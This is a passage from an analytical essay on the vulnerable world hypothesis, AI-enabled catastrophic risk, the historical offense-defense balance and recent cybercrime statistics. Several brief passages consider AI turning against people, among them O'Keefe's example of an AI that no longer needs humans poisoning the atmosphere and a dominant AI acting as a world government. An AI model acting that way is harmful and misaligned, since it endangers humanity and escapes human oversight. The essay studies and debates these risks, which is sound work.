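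Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", a legal saying about rules written with an extreme case in mind. He thought policies designed around unlikely catastrophes could go wrong in the same way. Extreme scenarios can also support the opposite conclusion, because too much government could cause a catastrophe too. He thought Bostrom should have looked as hard for new dangers of governance as for new benefits. He preferred to improve the quality of governance, so that it brought more benefits and fewer harms.

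Bostrom can partly answer this objection because he recommends starting with modest measures, such as better tracking of dangerous materials, that are worth having even if the hypothesis is false. But the objection is strong against the Panopticon, because its harms would be certain while its benefits would depend on a technology that may never exist.

### What alignment leaves unsolved

Nielsen is more worried than Hanson. In his 2025 essay he asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill most people. His question is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis, which also covers technologies that only a superpower could afford. Nielsen thinks it likely that such recipes exist and that superintelligent AI would find them much sooner than people would.

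One of Nielsen's examples shows how a recipe could stay hidden. He describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a single intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry. Nielsen has not worked through the calculations in detail, and the example shows only that people might not know if Earth had a comparable weakness, not that it has one.

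Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and refuse requests that society considers too dangerous. Nielsen accepts that this reduces the risk of AI acting against everyone's wishes. But it doesn't solve the problem of what people will do with the power AI gives them. If one company's model refuses to help with a weapon, an army or a careless developer can build one that doesn't refuse. The knowledge that cures diseases can also help cause them, so developers can't remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

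Nielsen compares the problem to fire. People became safer from fire by changing their buildings, with fire-resistant materials, alarms and inspections, rather than by making matches that can't burn houses down. According to figures in his earlier essay, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. The comparison shows that society can live with a destructive technology that everyone has. But it also shows that one person with a match can force everyone else to spend heavily on protection, and these defenses took millennia to develop.

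Bostrom writes that the best skeptical reply to his scenarios is that police, regulators and other institutions will respond as they always have, and that they will have superintelligent AI to help them too. He expects this to work well in the short term. But AI could reveal new dangers faster than institutions can adapt, and a simple weapon need not have an equally simple defense.

He also argues that much alignment work makes things worse, because it makes AI a more attractive product and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities. This is harder to establish than his claim that alignment is not enough, because it depends on how quickly companies would have advanced without that work and whether less reliable AI would have done more harm in the meantime.

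The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that one AI system may come to dominate the world, in which case the outcome depends entirely on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies have every reason to pay for it anyway. A dominant and well-aligned system might remove the vulnerability by stopping anyone from building a weapon, but it would then be acting as a world government, with the dangers that Bostrom describes.

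Developers might also align AI to refuse to invent anything that human institutions can't handle. Scientists foresaw the danger of nuclear chain reactions before anyone built a bomb, so AI might foresee such dangers too. The rule would help as long as every sufficiently capable system followed it. Once some systems didn't, defenders would again need to restrict access to those systems or catch the people using them.

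### Looking into the urn

Some critics think the urn makes invention seem more random than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers should map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without checking tens of thousands of parts because he knows how they fit together. Bostrom also allows that people may get some clues about a ball before they pull it out.

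A map of easy ways to destroy civilization could make restrictions much more precise, but an accurate one would be dangerous. The people who drew it would face Szilard's dilemma, because they would have to explain the danger to persuade others to avoid it. Nielsen admits that such puzzles attract him as a scientist, but he thinks researchers should resist trying to prove that a recipe for ruin exists. This leaves the hypothesis very hard to test, since nobody can examine every possible technology and only a catastrophe would prove it conclusively.

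Ćirković's other criticism is that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would use such a weapon. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if he is right, oppressive surveillance could increase the number of attempts it is supposed to stop. In the example with 100 million people, a system that stopped 99.8% of attempts but made people twice as likely to attack would leave 0.2 expected successes, twice the limit it was built to meet.

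## The historical record of attack and defense

Hanson saw no clear trend in the damage that individuals and small groups do. In December 2023, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued more broadly that the balance between offense and defense has rarely changed much, even when technology has changed completely. If he is right, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence, because aircraft and computers did not upset it.

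### War deaths, computers and genomes

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate mostly varied between about one and 100 deaths per 100,000 people, but had almost no long-run trend. It was about as high around 1640, when armies fought with muskets, pikes and horses, as around 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

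The graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large swings look small. In a world of eight billion people, one death per 100,000 is 80,000 deaths a year, while 100 per 100,000 is eight million. The rate could stay within that range for another six centuries even if several catastrophes occurred.

Computers are the closest historical parallel to symmetric access to AI. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold for criminals and their victims alike. A criminal's phone can now do more than a large company's machines could then. Even so, hackers have neither taken over nor disappeared. Companies still suffer break-ins, but most do business online anyway.

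Genome sequencing is Tabarrok's weakest example. Its cost has fallen about a million-fold, with no visible rise in biological attacks. But sequencing only reads DNA, while an attacker has to make a pathogen. Most of the price fall is also weak evidence, because sequencing was still too expensive for terrorists while it happened. By late 2023, sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years.

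### How losses lead to better defenses

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that helps only with attacks is less useful to them than it seems. In September 2026, for example, the hacking group ShinyHunters reportedly broke into a rival gang's website and demanded money and a public apology (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026). But this explanation fits two states that can invade each other better than it fits a gang attacking a hospital, because the gang's need to guard against other gangs doesn't make the hospital any safer.

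Another explanation is that people spend more on defense when attacks become easier. Accurate rifles let assassins shoot from a distance instead of walking up with a pistol, yet assassins killed three American presidents between 1865 and 1901 and only one in the 125 years since. One reason is that presidents now travel in armored cars and speak behind bulletproof glass. A new kind of attack therefore costs defenders at most the price of the cheapest good response. However, the Secret Service stopped driving presidents in open cars only after a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in one.

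A small model shows how far this adjustment goes. Suppose a company could lose an amount V, and the chance of losing it is A/(A + D), the formula in which only the ratio of attack to defense matters. The company chooses D to minimize its spending plus its expected loss:

D + V × A/(A + D)

The best choice is D = √(VA) − A, which gives these results:

| Attacker invests | Value at stake | Company spends on defense | Chance of loss | Spending plus expected loss |
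|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | $9 million | 10% | $19 million |
| $4 million | $100 million | $9 million (no response) | 31% | $40 million |
| $4 million | $100 million | $16 million (best response) | 20% | $36 million |
| $4 million | $400 million | $36 million (best response) | 10% | $76 million |

When the attacker invests four times as much, the company's best response prevents about half of the increase in risk, but the total burden still almost doubles. In the last row, the company also has four times as much to protect, so it spends more and the chance of loss returns to 10%. Anyone who looked only at the share of value lost would see no change from the first row, even though both sides quadrupled their investments.

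Defense may have improved online in a way that loss statistics hardly show, because people responded by putting more at risk. They moved their banking and shopping to the internet because they could protect them there, and would have moved much less otherwise. Encryption was crucial to that protection. During the Second World War, elite teams had a real chance of reading an enemy's messages. Now anyone can download free software whose encryption even governments struggle to break, so the balance between code makers and code breakers has shifted enormously toward defense.

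Defenders also need time to adjust. The cost of computing fell ten-million-fold over about 50 years, or tenfold every seven years. Withers found that the price of a given level of AI ability was falling at least tenfold every year. A company that takes three years to replace an old system could keep up with the fall in computing costs much more easily than with the fall in AI prices.

### What war deaths leave out

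Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, found Tabarrok's argument useful but not reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (O'Keefe, 2024) mainly concerns AI that turns against people, though most of its replies to Tabarrok also apply to people who misuse AI.

Deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attacking is easy, but it also predicts longer wars when defending is easy, and long wars can kill more people. Defenders had a strong advantage for much of the First World War, which was one of the deadliest wars in history. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

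O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1%. He takes this as a sign that strong states have gradually absorbed weaker ones. But territory is an imperfect measure too, since farming and better administration also made large states possible. And the number of independent countries has risen greatly since 1945, as empires broke up.

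His more important objection is that a temporary advantage can do permanent harm. Strong states have repeatedly conquered or wiped out weaker societies, and the losers were not helped if the balance between attack and defense later recovered. The long-run average that Tabarrok relies on can stay flat despite any number of such conquests. An attacker who expects the advantage to be brief also has a reason to strike quickly.

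O'Keefe also describes attackers to whom Tabarrok's first mechanism does not apply because they have nothing to defend. An AI system that no longer needed people to maintain it could poison the atmosphere without endangering itself. The nearest human equivalents are the few attackers who do not care whether they survive.

Finally, he argues that the worst wars have become deadlier. By his reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide in a year, but several have done so since. A commenter suggests instead that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's people but barely affected the global rate, while the world wars drew in many countries together. This weakens the claim that weapons explain the trend, but it is not very comforting, because a world war, unlike separate local wars,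 does not leave most of the world untouched.

### What a clean record can support

Some of the events that worry people most have never happened. That is evidence that they are rare, and a simple calculation shows how strong the evidence is.

Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening each year, independent of other years. The chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, n years without the event would be surprising. So if the event hasn't happened in n years, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

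| Clean record | Length | Upper limit on the yearly rate | Chance of an event within ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war has ended civilization since 1400 | About 600 years | 0.5% | 5% |
| Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945 | 81 years | 3.7% | 31% |
| Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic since sequencing became cheap | About 11 years | 27% | 96% |
| No cyberattack has crippled a national economy since the announcement of Mythos Preview | 8 months | None | – |

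These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Eleven years without a deliberate pandemic rule out very little, so showing that one is very unlikely requires other evidence, such as how hard the pathogen is to make. The record in the last row is shorter than a year, which makes 3/n greater than 1, so it puts no useful limit on the yearly rate.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. In 1400, and for centuries afterward, nobody had a weapon that could end civilization, so most of the 600 years in the first row were not tests. Only the years when somebody had such a weapon should count, which reduces the record to 81 years at most. If AI makes an attack much easier, the count may have to start again from zero.

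Survivorship also biases the historical record, because any civilization that can study its past has survived so far, however high the risk was. Suppose 1,000 worlds each had a 1% chance per year of destroying themselves. After 600 years, only about two would remain. A historian on either one could apply the rule of three and conclude that the yearly risk was below 0.5%, which is half its true value.

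Survivorship bias only affects the record of disasters that leave no one to record them. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation, and that would leave billions of witnesses. No war since 1400 has killed that large a share, and survivorship bias does not explain why. The record Tabarrok cites is therefore reasonable evidence about most wars and crimes, weaker evidence about devastation by weapons that are only decades old, and almost no evidence about extinction.

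### Losses and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Computer crime has not taken over the world since Tabarrok wrote, but reported losses have grown much faster than the economy. The longest official series comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which the FBI set up for victims to report online crime. These figures are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), with the average loss calculated from them:

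| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million | $790 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Reported cybercrime losses roughly quintupled between 2020 and 2025, while the American economy grew by less than 50%. The number of complaints rose by only 27%, so a greater willingness to report crimes explains little of the increase. The 2025 losses still equal about 0.07% of the American economy, though the true total is higher because many victims never report the crimes (CyberScoop, *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, 2026).

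The increase is weak evidence about hacking, however, because fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments alone, usually by sending the money themselves. Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, or 4%, though victims may not know when a criminal has used it. Reported ransomware losses were only $32 million, which the FBI calls artificially low because the figure usually excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

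Counts of ransomware victims are more informative, and they reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Check Point found 2,830 victims on the websites where gangs publish stolen data. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives another firm's count of 2,627, up 61% from a year earlier. But both counts rely on the gangs' own claims, and victims or officials had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks.

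AI is one possible cause of the rise. Nord Security, which counted 2,894 attacks, instead attributes it to the ransomware market recovering after police operations against several large gangs kept the 2025 figures low. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), many gangs now skip encryption and threaten to publish stolen files, which lets them attack more victims with less work. They still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched flaws.

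An estimated 28% of victims paid a ransom in 2025, the lowest share on record, according to Help Net Security. Better backups and a firmer refusal to pay are the kind of adjustment to expect if Tabarrok is right. If the number of victims rises by half, a one-third fall in the share who pay keeps the number of payments level. Victims who refuse may still have to rebuild their systems or see their files published.

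The best recent evidence for stability comes from Britain. The NCSC handled 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 the following year (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, 2025). In the year to August 2026 it handled only 80, though total reports rose slightly to 1,831 (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). The AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks did not make any new class of attack possible (techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, 2026). The NCSC still judged that the threat had grown faster than the country's defenses.

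Counts of serious incidents are small, so they can change a lot by chance. New Zealand had three "highly significant" incidents in the first three months of 2026, its first since the 2021/22 financial year, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Neither country's figures are enough to establish a trend.

### Faster attacks and larger thefts

Some attacks have become much faster. In some of the break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a Google company, one criminal group gets into a network and hands it over to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports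 that only 9% of the 2025 investigations involved a handover.

More worryingly, Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first attack on a flaw came an average of seven days before the release of a fix. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could skew this average heavily. Still, installing fixes faster can't protect defenders from attacks that come before the fix.

Defenders have become better at noticing intruders. Organizations discovered 52% of the 2025 break-ins themselves, up from 43% the year before. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, slightly longer than the 11 days in 2024 but far less than the 146 days *M-Trends 2026* gives for 2015. Part of this long-run fall may reflect the growth of ransomware, since ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand money. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused break-ins, and attributes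 most of that year's break-ins to ordinary human and organizational failures.

Averages can also hide growth in the worst cases. The largest cryptocurrency thefts before 2025 were worth around $500 million to $620 million at the time, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. Thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. The Binance theft was larger than all other cryptocurrency thefts in either year combined, although other companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

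Before the Bybit theft of about $1.5 billion, cryptocurrency exchanges had gone about 15 years without a theft that large. By the rule of three, that record ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 20%, so it was weak evidence that exchanges were safe.

How much AI contributed is unclear. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that investigators blame North Korean hackers, and that how quickly the thieves moved the money suggests automation. But Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, a common way for attackers to get in, and the company later found other points of entry.

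Governments are responding to the danger much as the equilibrium argument implies they would. In Britain, enrollment in a free service that warns organizations about suspected attacks rose 52% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The government has also announced £60 million for the first phase of an automated national defense system and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in important networks. Even so, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

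The official figures end too early to confirm or refute this warning. The FBI's series ends in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the British series ends in August 2026, two months before security firms began turning victims away.
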